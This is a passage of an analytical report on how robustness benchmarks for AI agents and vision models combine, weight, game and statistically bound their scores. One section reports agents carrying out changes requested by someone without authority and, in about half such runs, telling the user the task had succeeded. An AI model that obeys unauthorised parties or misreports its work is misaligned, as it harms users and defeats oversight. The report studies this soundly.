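For example, suppose people in a household often add remarks to their instructions, so distracting clauses make up 30% of the disturbances a robot meets instead of 4.5%. If the other 21 perturbations share the remaining 70% equally, OpenVLA-OFT's perturbed score falls from 48.6% to 35.8%, while UniVLA's rises from 39.7% to 42.9%. UniVLA, which came last in the published ranking, now scores higher than OpenVLA-OFT. This reweighting requires a separate result for each perturbation, so it can't be done from the composites alone.

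The mix of test questions affects an agent's average score more when its performance varies widely between types of question. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared two models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o scored about 91% on one set and 55% on the other, so its expected success rate is 87% if nine in ten questions come from the easier set and 59% if nine in ten come from the harder one. Changing the mix made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

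Usage logs can show how often each disturbance occurs, but short logs are unreliable for rare events. A disturbance that affects one task in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a log of 200 tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses a range of possible operational profiles instead of a single estimate when the log is small.

Disturbances also occur together in real use, but most tests apply them one at a time. Lia and Roy Dipta found that four hazards together lowered the average pass rate by 38 points, compared with 67 points when their separate losses are added up. The hazards often broke the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that agents succeeded 45% of the time under pairs of medium-strength perturbations, compared with 62% under the harder perturbation of each pair alone. Neither adding up the separate losses nor taking the largest one reliably estimates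 the combined effect.

### Exposure, failure rate and cost

Even a perfectly matched average counts every failure equally. Zhao keeps severity separate for this reason, and suggests that a reliability claim state which failures it covers, such as disclosing a customer's private account details. Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall score.

The expected-cost formula for setting weights accounts for severity, because each disturbance adds its exposure (the share of tasks in which it is present) times the failure rate times the cost of a failure. The failure rate must be measured over all of those tasks, including any in which the agent never notices the disturbance, or the formula will overstate the loss. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Expected Annual Loss* similarly multiplies exposure, yearly frequency and past loss ratios to compare natural hazards.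 *CASEL* (2026) applies the idea to single actions, multiplying the probability that an agent's next tool call is wrong by the harm it would do, so that the agent can check or ask for approval first.

Claude Fable 5.1's results show how much the cost matters. It fails 3.4% of ordinary tasks and 54.4% of those in which someone without authority asks for a change. Suppose such a request is present in one task in 1,000, and that an ordinary failure costs $5 of an employee's time. The frequency and the costs here are invented, but the failure rates are the measured ones. For 10,000 tasks, the expected losses are:

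| | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 9,990 | 10 |
| Expected failures | 340 | 5.4 |
| Loss if every failure costs $5 | $1,698 | $27 |
| Loss if giving in to the request costs $5,000 | $1,698 | $27,200 |

If the agent only manages shopping lists, the third row applies. The weakness accounts for less than 2% of the total loss, and the developer should work on ordinary failures first. If the agent makes payments and the request redirects one to the wrong account, the fourth row applies, and the same weakness accounts for 94% of the loss. The average success rate is 96.5% in both cases, and removing the weakness would raise it by only 0.05 points. The weakness and ordinary failures cause equal losses when giving in to a request costs about $312.

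The calculation assumes that the agent is no more careful when the stakes are higher. That seems fair, since Lia and Roy Dipta found that agents followed these requests about as often when they involved money or passwords as when the change was reversible. The harm may also grow because nobody notices the mistake. In about half of the runs where agents read such a message, they acted on it and told the user the task had succeeded.

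Expected loss is also an average, and is most useful to an operator large enough to absorb an occasional large loss. A small business that gives this agent 500 payment tasks a year has an expected yearly loss of $1,360 from unauthorised requests. It would lose nothing in roughly three years out of four, and $5,000 or more in the fourth. A business that couldn't survive that loss has good reason to demand a minimum score in that family, regardless of the agent's average score.

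## What happens when a composite score becomes a target

Once customers choose agents by a published score, developers have a reason to raise that score, whether or not the agent gets better at its job. Goodhart's law describes the likely result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of it. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The popular version is too strong for robustness tests, because some of the work that raises a score also makes an agent more robust.

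### Where the effort goes

Suppose a piece of work costs k and raises an agent's scores in n families by g₁ to gₙ. If the families have weights w₁ to wₙ, then:

rise in composite per unit of cost = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) ÷ k

A developer who cares only about the composite score starts with the work that raises it most per unit of effort. If the work improves only one family of perturbations, the composite rises by that family's weight times its gain, so a family can be a priority because it is easy to improve or because its weight is large. If the work improves several families, their weighted gains add up. Improvement on a perturbation outside the test adds nothing to the score, because its weight is zero.

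Suppose a composite gives equal weight to ten types of perturbation, and five of them are versions of adding a second tool with the same name. A week's work on duplicate names raises each of those five scores by 4 points, which raises the composite by 2. A week's work on timeouts raises one score by 10 points and the composite by 1. A developer trying to raise the composite will work on duplicate names. But if users meet timeouts as often as duplicate names, the work on timeouts would prevent two and a half times as many failures.

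### Measuring overlap between tests

Work on one perturbation can also help with another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this for ImageNet-C, the test of 15 image corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. Noise and blur can illustrate the method:

1. Make a noisy copy and a blurred copy of the training images.
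2. Train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean images, one partly on noisy images and one partly on blurred images.
3. Make a noisy copy and a blurred copy of the test images.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean, noisy and blurred test images.
5. Compute each network's retention ratio under noise and under blur.
6. Compute how much of the benefit of training on one corruption carries over to the other, in both directions, and take the average.

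A network's gain is its retention ratio minus the standard network's. The overlap score is then:

overlap = ½ × [(noise-trained gain on blur ÷ blur-trained gain on blur) + (blur-trained gain on noise ÷ noise-trained gain on noise)]

Suppose the standard network keeps 60% of its clean accuracy under blur, the blur-trained network 85% and the noise-trained network 70%. Training on blur then adds 25 points and training on noise adds 10, a ratio of 0.4. If the same calculation for noise gives 0.3, the overlap is the average, 0.35. Two identical corruptions score 1, and negative results count as 0.

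Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and noise, blur and pixelation also overlapped considerably. Eight of the 15 corruptions (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) overlapped most with the rest, so a method that helps with one of them tends to improve several parts of the composite score.

The next table compares a standard ResNet-50 with four networks trained on altered images to make them more robust. The figures are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The last two columns show errors on corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere within it.

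| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment cut the error by 22 points on the overlapping corruptions and by 10 on the others, but DeepAugment, ANT and Stylized-ImageNet all did worse than the standard network on the border and obstruction corruptions. AugMix did slightly better than the standard network on border and no worse on obstruction, so a network can score well on ImageNet-C without doing worse on untested corruptions.

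Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the imbalance in ImageNet-C. That is plausible, but noise and blur may be easier to fix, in which case developers would have made most of their progress on them under any weights. Border and obstruction are also an unfavourable case, because the researchers picked them for having no overlap with any of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

Testers can use overlap to choose a better mix of perturbations. In a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, with overlap among the corruptions in each group. They built thousands of small tests and checked how well each one predicted the accuracy that 21 networks lost on real photographs and drawings. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, tests with six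 corruptions from two groups had an average correlation of 0.70 with the real losses. Taking one corruption from each of the six groups raised this to 0.76, as high as with twelve corruptions from four groups. The improvement is modest but requires no extra test runs.

### Training that resembles the test

Training can raise an average score while making some results much worse. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a network on images with random noise and tested it on 15 corruptions of small photographs. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 92% on one kind of noise, but fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% at reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues explain that noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so the network learned to rely on the coarse structure of the image, which fog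 and low contrast disturb.

The aggregation rule determines whether this looks like progress. The noise-trained network had a mean corruption error of 98, barely better than the ordinary network's baseline of 100, because the metric gives heavy weight to mistakes in fog, where the ordinary network made few.

Training on more varied image changes did better. AutoAugment applies a mixture of changes that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the two changes that also appeared in the test. A network trained on the rest still averaged 86% accuracy, had a mean corruption error of 64 and beat the ordinary network on all but one corruption.

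However, removing the exact test corruptions from the training data doesn't make the test independent of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. A network trained on such overlays does well on motion blur without having been trained on it.

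To find out how much of the reported progress depended on such similarities, Mintun and colleagues built a second test from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They matched its difficulty to ImageNet-C's, so that a standard ResNet-50 mislabelled about 58% of the images in both tests. The table shows how many percentage points each training method cut from that error on each test. The last column divides the cut on the second test by the cut on ImageNet-C.

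| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on unlike corruptions | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, score almost the same on ImageNet-C. On a second test, whose corruptions are unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Five robust networks that relied mainly on other methods showed no consistent decline on the second test, which suggests that it isn't simply harder.

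DeepAugment kept 58% of its gain here but did worse than the standard network on border and obstruction. A result on one set of unfamiliar corruptions therefore does not show how well a method transfers in general.

### Training an agent on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on agents. They compared two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for calling the right tool with the right arguments. One version, already public, was trained on about 4,000 clean tasks. They trained the other on about 4,000 tasks with perturbations from three of the four families in AgentRobustBench, leaving out runtime errors. The training tasks differed from the test tasks, but the perturbations were of the same 16 types.

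Training on perturbed tasks raised the composite from 0.404 to 0.463 and left the clean score at about 64%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many more of the 3,522 perturbed runs succeeded.

| Family | Included in training | Clean-trained | Perturbation-trained | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | 61.8% | 63.4% | 13 |
| Extra tools | Yes | 49.5% | 49.6% | 1 |
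| Misleading tool information | Yes | 18.8% | 31.2% | 86 |
| Runtime errors | No | 32.3% | 41.2% | 106 |

Just over half of the extra successes came from the one perturbation family that the training left out. The gap between the clean score and the score under runtime errors shrank by about 27%. Training on extra tools, by contrast, had almost no effect on that family. Therefore, if a composite score rises after training on its perturbations, the rise does not by itself show that the agent learned only the test.

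The types of failure suggest why the training helped with runtime errors. The clean-trained model gave up without a second tool call in 380 runs, while the perturbation-trained model did so in about 240. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, but total failures fell by 13%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the perturbation-trained model had become more persistent.

That is real transfer, but it may be narrow, because one correct retry is enough to pass. When the same timeout could recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. An agent that has learned to retry once may not cope much better with a longer outage.

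A second comparison separates transfer from the effect of training on a particular family. Zhou and colleagues trained two more models on equal numbers of perturbed tasks. The first was trained only on wording changes and extra tools, and its accuracy with misleading tool information was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the clean-trained model. The second was also trained on misleading tool information and reached 30.3%. So about 4 points of the improvement came from training on the other families and about 7 from adding misleading tool information. The error range for the 4-point gain is 1.6 to 6.8 points, which doesn't account for chance differences between training runs.

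The additional 7 points could still be useful, since an agent that has learned to compare tools' stated costs will do better wherever costs matter. But some tests add a wrong tool whose name ends in "Budget" or "Fast", and an agent could score well by avoiding those endings without reading the costs. A tester could check which of these the agent has learned by using new endings, or by sometimes putting the old endings on the right tool.

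### Choosing the tests and the submissions

A company can also raise its published score without improving its agent, for instance by choosing which perturbations to report. A different model leads each of the four perturbation families in AgentRobustBench: LoopTool-32B for wording, MUA-RL-32B for extra tools, Qwen3-32B for misleading tool information and Qwen3-14B for runtime errors. The developer of any of these models could publish accurate results that put its model first by reporting only the family that model leads.

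Developers can also submit many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and their votes determine each model's rating. Like a composite robustness score, the rating combines many results into one influential number, though the site doesn't test robustness. The study found that Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and reports that the site let some companies keep unfavourable scores private. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

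Choosing the best score inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose each score equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the best of two scores is 0.56s too high, the best of ten is 1.54s too high and the best of 27 is about 2s too high. If the versions differ in quality, the best score will usually be even higher, though part of that increase is genuine.

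Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These trials show that choosing the higher-scoring submission can change a model's rank, but they don't establish the typical size of the effect. The paper's simulation doesn't establish it either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

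The site's operators disputed the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is noise. It adds that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. LMArena is right about the noise, but publishing the higher of two noisy scores is what causes the bias. The Decoder reported that the operators also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version users prefer. That is a good reason to test several versions, but the published rating should then come from new votes on the chosen one.

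Singh and colleagues propose that every submitted score stay public permanently and that each company test only a few versions at a time, for example three. Under a policy updated in April 2026, the site, now called Arena, requires a company to confirm in writing that the unreleased model it tests is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the release doesn't follow within two weeks. These rules stop a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but they don't by themselves stop it from picking the luckiest of several scores.

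The same practice could easily decide the top places in a robustness ranking. In AgentRobustBench, where the top three composite scores are too close to separate, the best of ten equally good versions could score more than a point above its true value. This is an upper estimate, because versions tested on the same tasks share some of the same chance error.

### Whether a breakdown is harder to game

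Reporting results for each perturbation exposes some of these problems. Readers can see the losses in fog and at low contrast in Yin and colleagues' separate results. If buyers look at each result, a developer can't make up for neglecting a difficult family of perturbations with easy gains elsewhere.

But developers can train for every published result. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LAION-C* while checking that their new image test was solvable. The test uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from bent vertical lines or covering parts of it with stickers. When they trained a large model on images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose on all six, for example from 51.2% to 93.6% for vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% for stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted images barely changed (99.8% to 99.2%).

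Someone who saw only the final six scores would think the model was broadly robust. Li and colleagues stress that this kind of training is not a sensible way to improve robustness and ask developers not to train on their test.

Developers may even train for a test by accident. Li and colleagues built LAION-C because the huge collections of web images used for training already contain blur, noise and compression errors like those in ImageNet-C. A modern model may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen similar images.

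Per-perturbation reporting also gives developers no more reason than a composite does to work on perturbation families outside the test. A table of all 15 ImageNet-C results would have shown that DeepAugment's gains were uneven, but not that it did worse on border and obstruction, which were not in the test. A company that plans to advertise one result can also choose the version that happens to do best on it. Single results are noisier than the composite, so luck can inflate them more.

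### Hidden weights, new tests and held-out families

Hiding the weights is the weakest of the common defences. A developer who doesn't know the weights can still work towards their expected values, and overlapping families will still reward the same work several times. The weights are also hard to keep secret if the tester publishes both the composite and the family scores. With four families whose weights sum to 1, three agents with sufficiently different profiles are usually enough to work them out:

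composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + (1 − w₁ − w₂ − w₃)x₄

Each agent supplies one such equation, and the three weights are the unknowns. To keep the weights hidden, the tester would have to withhold the family scores, which buyers need to apply their own priorities. Withholding the scores would also prevent outsiders from checking the composite.

Replacing the tests periodically works better, because training for last year's perturbations helps less with this year's. Testers can publish each old set in full when they retire it, so the secrecy is temporary. The main drawback is that scores from different years are no longer comparable unless testers rerun the older agents, which companies may have withdrawn by then. Mintun and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the difficulty of their two tests, although only for one standard network. New tests can also become less realistic. Li and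 colleagues accepted highly artificial distortions because models had probably already seen the realistic ones.

Held-out perturbation families measure transfer most directly. The tester publishes some families for developers to work on and keeps others for the final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend this kind of split for image corruptions and say the two groups should be unlike each other.

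Holding out a single type of perturbation isn't enough. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one corruption and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, but training still included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Similarly, in AgentRobustBench, holding out one of the five versions of duplicate tool names would reveal little, but holding out all runtime errors did reveal something new.

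Outsiders can't inspect the held-out tasks. If some of them are impossible, as many of the heavily altered outputs in ToolRobustBench seem to have been, only the tester can notice. Developers also can't see what their agent did wrong. A tester can reduce both problems by describing each held-out family in general terms, publishing a few examples and letting an independent auditor check the rest. But even a general description helps developers prepare, so the tester has to give up some protection in return for scrutiny.

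Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Yin and colleagues warn against overfitting to held-out corruptions, which can happen even if developers never see them. For example, a developer can overfit by submitting 50 versions and keeping whichever scores best on the hidden test. Testers therefore need to limit the number of submissions and replace the held-out families from time to time.

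## The statistical limits of a detailed breakdown

Each cell of a breakdown rests on fewer runs than the composite, so chance affects it more.

### The margin of error in one cell

If an agent's true success rate is p and a tester gives it n separate tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, a distance called the 95% margin of error. With 25 runs and a true rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 25), or 0.1, so the margin is about 20 percentage points. With 600 runs, it is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

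| Runs | Margin at 50% success (points) | A result based on this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 | One model and one family in AgentPerturb |
| 200 | 6.9 | One model, perturbation and severity in LIBERO-MOR |
| 600 | 4.0 | One model and perturbation in LIBERO-MOR |
| 3,522 | 1.7 | One model's composite in AgentRobustBench |

At AgentPerturb's cell size, two equally good models could easily score 40% and 60% in the same family. On APEX-Agents, where the grader gives partial credit, scores vary somewhat less than the formula assumes, so 20 points is an upper limit.

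The formula fails for extreme results. If an agent fails all 25 tasks, the estimated margin is zero, even though an agent with a true success rate of 11% would fail all 25 about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against margins of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Small cells can still reveal a collapse, because 25 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely at a success rate of 50%, but they can't distinguish two agents that are five points apart.

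### Runs that share a task

The formula treats every run as independent evidence, but Chen and colleagues drew LIBERO-MOR's 600 runs per perturbation from only 40 tasks, with 15 runs of each. If a robot can't open a particular drawer, its 15 failures on that task add little evidence beyond the first.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the adjustment for shared tasks as a sliding scale. If runs of the same task are unrelated, the margin stays at 4 points. If they always agree, the test has only 40 observations and the margin is 15.5 points. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.2 would nearly double the 4-point margin, to 7.8 points.

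Repeating the same tasks can't remove this uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) simulates an agent attempting 20 tasks 100 times each, with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Counting all 2,000 runs as separate tasks gives an expected margin of error of about 2 points, while the correct margin for tasks of this kind is about 13. Even unlimited repeats would leave it near 13, because the agent would still have tried only 20 tasks. The wider margin doesn't apply to someone who cares only about those 20 tasks, but most readers want to know how an agent will do on similar ones.

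### Why AgentRobustBench has margins of 1.6 and 7 points

Splitting the results explains only a small part of the gap between the margins that Zhou and colleagues give for each composite and for each family's drop from the clean score. Qwen3-14B solved about half of its 1,194 runs with runtime errors, which gives a margin of 2.8 points. Its clean score comes from only 199 tasks and has a margin of 6.0. For the difference between two separate samples, the margins combine as:

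√(2.8² + 6.0²) = 6.6

The published figure is 6.7. Subtracting the composite from the same clean score would give a margin of about 6.2 points, so the composite measures a drop only slightly more precisely than the breakdown does.

The composite's margin of error of 1.6 points is also too small when applied to new tasks, because the 3,522 perturbed runs are variations on the same 199 tasks. If all versions of a task succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 7 points. The true margin is between these two figures.

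A small clean sample can also distort a whole row of the table. In LIBERO-MOR, the same 200 clean runs supply the denominator for all 66 of a model's retention ratios. If UniVLA's clean score of 79% were five points too low by chance, every one of its ratios would be about 6% too high. The error would not affect comparisons between perturbations for UniVLA, because those ratios share the denominator.

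### What pairing gains

The published margins on the drops match the formula for two unrelated sets of tasks, but the clean and perturbed runs often use the same ones. A paired analysis looks at how each task's result changes. Some tasks are hard in both conditions and others easy in both, and these no longer add noise. If a perturbation turns a share b of all tasks from success to failure and a share c from failure to success:

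standard error of the drop = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

In AgentRobustBench, the clean-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 127 of 199 tasks without perturbation and 112 when the requests contained typos. The drop is 7.5 points and the published margin is 9.5, so the drop could be due to chance. But if, for example, typos had made the model fail 21 tasks it had solved and solve 6 it had failed, the paired margin would be 5.0 points, and the drop would exceed it.

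Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be significant on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half the problems, the gap must be 11 points in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

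Repeats help when comparing two conditions because pairing has already removed much of the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from models answering the same question differently each time. Repeating the same tasks can therefore often make a comparison much more precise, although a precise estimate of the success rate itself requires more tasks.

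Pairing doesn't make a very small cell reliable. Suppose an agent solves 15 of 25 tasks clean and only 10 of those 15, and no others, under perturbation. The paired formula gives a drop of 20 points with a margin of 16, which looks significant, but an exact calculation is safer when only five tasks changed. If the perturbation had no effect, each of the five would be equally likely to change in either direction, and all five would change the same way 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the drop isn't quite significant.

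Wang also points out that the effect of pairing depends on which two agents are compared, so a leaderboard with one error bar per agent can't show it. Two agents with overlapping error bars may still differ clearly when compared task by task.

### Testing 462 cells at once

A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. AgentRobustBench tests 21 models on 22 perturbations, which gives 462 cells. If no perturbation had any effect, about 23 cells (462 × 0.05) would still look significant, and about half of those would look like improvements.

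The wording family comes close to this situation. The published drop exceeds its margin in five of the family's 84 cells, and chance alone would make about four significant, so the count gives little evidence that wording changes matter. But all five cells are for typos, which lowered the score of every one of the 21 models, by an average of 7.7 points. That pattern is much stronger evidence than any single cell. The 21 results aren't independent, though, because every model received the same misspelled requests, and a few badly garbled ones could have lowered all the scores.

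The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 462 tests, a drop must be about 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and none of the five typo results would pass. More generally, if an uncorrected test would detect a failure four times out of five, the corrected test would detect it about one time in seven.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result against 5% ÷ 462, the next against 5% ÷ 461 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results it reports. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and reports all of them down to the last one whose probability under chance is at most 5% × k ÷ 462, where k is its position in the ranking. Since many of the other cells in AgentRobustBench show large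 drops, this method would probably keep most of the five typo results.

Recent agent studies limit the statistical power lost to correction by naming a few main comparisons in advance. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests how tool design affects agents, applies Holm's method to seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg to comparisons for individual models. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) applies Holm's method to four main comparisons. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) leaves its margins uncorrected but labels its results for individual models as descriptive. Xu and colleagues were similarly cautious when they tested whether perturbations change the length of an agent's runs. Two of 28 comparisons were significant, about what chance would produce, and they said neither was strong evidence.

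Even on large tests, correcting for multiple comparisons can leave few distinguishable differences between agents. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Huang gave each software project equal weight and required a lead of at least two points. Compared individually, 39 of the 45 pairs were too close to call. After correction for all 45 comparisons, no gap could be distinguished from zero. These were overall scores. Scores in a detailed breakdown, each based on a fraction of the tasks, would be even harder to tell apart.

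How strict the threshold should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer looking for weaknesses can use a loose threshold and then rerun the flagged cells on new tasks, since a false alarm leads only to a few extra runs. Of 23 false alarms, about one would still look significant the second time. A company that claims its agent beats another in one family should have to meet the strict threshold.

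### Partial pooling

Another approach is to improve the estimates themselves through partial pooling, which moves each cell towards the average of its family. Noisy cells move furthest, because an unusually high or low score from a small sample is probably due partly to luck.

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, although it uses the formula to track an agent's skills, not to report test results. It amounts to adding some imaginary runs to the real ones. Suppose the family average is 70%, and the tester adds 20 imaginary runs, 14 of them successful:

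pooled rate = (successes + 14) ÷ (runs + 20)

| Result | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 25 | 60% | 64% |
| 360 of 600 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 31% |
| 0 of 600 | 0% | 2% |

In the third row, the agent failed all 25 runs, but the pooled table would give it a 31% success rate. An agent with a true rate of 31% would fail 25 times in a row only about once in 10,000 attempts, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The pooled estimate is wrong because it assumes that this cell resembles the rest of its family. OpenVLA-OFT breaks the same assumption, since its performance collapses when instructions contain distracting clauses but not when they are altered in other ways. With its 600 runs per cell, pooling would change that result only slightly, but with 25 runs the change would be much larger.

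The number of imaginary runs should depend on how much the cells really differ. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated forecasts, sets the weight on the measured value as:

weight = Kτ² ÷ (Kτ² + σ²)

Here K is the number of measurements, τ² is the true spread between groups and σ² is the noise in one measurement. If the groups hardly differ, the weight is small and pooling is strong. But τ² is hard to estimate from a family of only four or six cells. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats how much to smooth as an open practical question and recommends checking it against results that the method hasn't used.

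Pooling therefore suits a table of many similar cells, where the aim is to be right on average, but it is a poor way to look for rare collapses because it pulls extreme results toward those of the other cells. Testers who publish pooled rates should print the raw counts beside them.

### Quoting the best cell

Noise makes selective quotation more misleading. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% in all 12 perturbation families, and the tester runs 25 tasks in each. On average, the best of the 12 measured scores will be about 76% and the worst about 44%. The agent's developer could advertise the 76% while a competitor cites the 44%, and both would be quoting the table accurately. With 600 independent runs per family, the best and worst scores would average about 63% and 57%.

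The same bias can arise without any wish to mislead, because researchers naturally draw attention to their most striking result. AgentPerturb's finding that rewriting tool descriptions does about four times as much harm as adding or removing tools may be an example. It comes from one model's results on 67 altered tool lists, sorted into four kinds of edit. The model lost a net four successes in 19 runs when a description was rewritten, one in 19 when a tool was removed, and one in 23 when a tool was added. Xu and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, but a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell that it rests on a difference of three runs.

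Anyone who quotes a single cell should give its number of runs and the scores in the other perturbation families. Choosing a cell for its score biases that score, as choosing the best of several submissions does, and new runs of the chosen cell would remove the bias.

### Missing cells

A composite can also hide the fact that some cells are empty. Suppose nobody tests agent B, from the airline example, with misleading descriptions. Its average over the other three families is 90, compared with 74 when the fourth is included. Filling in the missing score with B's average gives 90 again. It is more honest to report a range. The missing score must lie between 0 and 100, so the average over four families lies between 67.5 and 92.5.

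A tester can compare agents fairly by using only the cells they all share. Xu and colleagues do this when comparing families, which leaves five of their ten models. Huang had to drop one of four groups of web tasks because one agent had no runs in it. The ranking of the four agents didn't change, but all their scores fell, and the comparison no longer covered tasks that depend on images.

Missing results are most harmful when they are missing for a reason related to performance. Xu and colleagues report only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks that completed the clean run and all 12 perturbed runs within the computing budget. If perturbations sometimes send agents into long loops, the tasks where this happened may be among those left out, and the published losses would then be too small. On τ²-bench, Huang counted 34 public submissions with results for retail tasks but only 18 for banking. Some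 companies may have submitted before the banking tasks existed, but a reader can't rule out that others left out a poor result.

### The cost of enough runs

Estimating a success rate of 50% with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 384 independent runs per cell. Twelve perturbation families at three severities make 36 cells, or about 13,800 runs for each agent. Whether this is practical depends mostly on the length of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 3,721 short tasks each in about 4.3 hours on one GPU. A Toolathlon task can take up to 200 turns, and Xu and colleagues could manage only 300 perturbed runs per model.

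Several methods try to reduce the number of runs needed. *HSPR* (2026) estimates a software agent's score on a full benchmark from a small number of tasks, using earlier agents' results to choose those tasks and to estimate results on the rest. This suits a composite score better than a breakdown, because earlier results are a poor guide to a failure that no earlier agent had, such as one model's near-total collapse after runtime errors in AgentRobustBench.

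*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead ends each part of a test once its margin of error is narrow enough. A tester can adapt this to a breakdown by starting with a few runs in every cell and using the rest in cells where the result is still uncertain. If a buyer requires 80% success under timeouts and an agent solves only two of the first ten tasks, more runs are unnecessary, because an agent that met the requirement would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten tasks. If the agent solves eight of the ten, the buyer needs many more runs to tell whether its true success rate is 70% or 90%.

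## How readers and leaderboards use scores with many parts

A leaderboard shows some numbers immediately and puts others in side columns or on other pages. It also lists agents in some order, and evidence from college rankings suggests that the order alone can change what people choose.

### What leaderboards show first

The researchers who proposed the reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, also publish it online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The page first shows reliability trends over time, followed by a table that ranks 15 agents by overall reliability. The table also gives each agent's accuracy and every component of the score, so readers can find the parts without opening another page. But it contains 270 numbers, 18 for each agent.

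The order changes a good deal if a reader sorts by another column. The table follows three of the 15 agents.

| Place by reliability | Accuracy | Place by robustness | Place by robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 74.6% | 7th (tied) | 10th |
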